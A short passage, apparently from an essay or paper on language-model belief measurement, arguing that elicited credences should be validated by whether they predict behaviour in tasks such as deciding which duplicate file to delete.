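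### An outside check

Defenders of stable attitudes also had to show that a scale that fits measures a real attitude, and part of their answer was that issue scales predict votes. The nearest equivalent for language models is Smolin and Wilder's predictions of decisions, but those decisions were answers to further prompts about the same patient, whereas people vote outside the interview.

Predicting whether a model's answer is correct is a different test from predicting a vote, because a vote is behaviour, and a false belief should predict behaviour as well as a true one. A closer parallel would be a task in which the claim matters but nobody asks the model about it. Suppose a model is tidying a computer's files, and a balanced set of prompts in separate conversations yields credences of 0.95 that one file is a duplicate and 0.60 that another is. If these numbers measure beliefs that guide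 what the model does, it should be more willing to delete the first file, and it should hesitate if it finds a difference between the copies.
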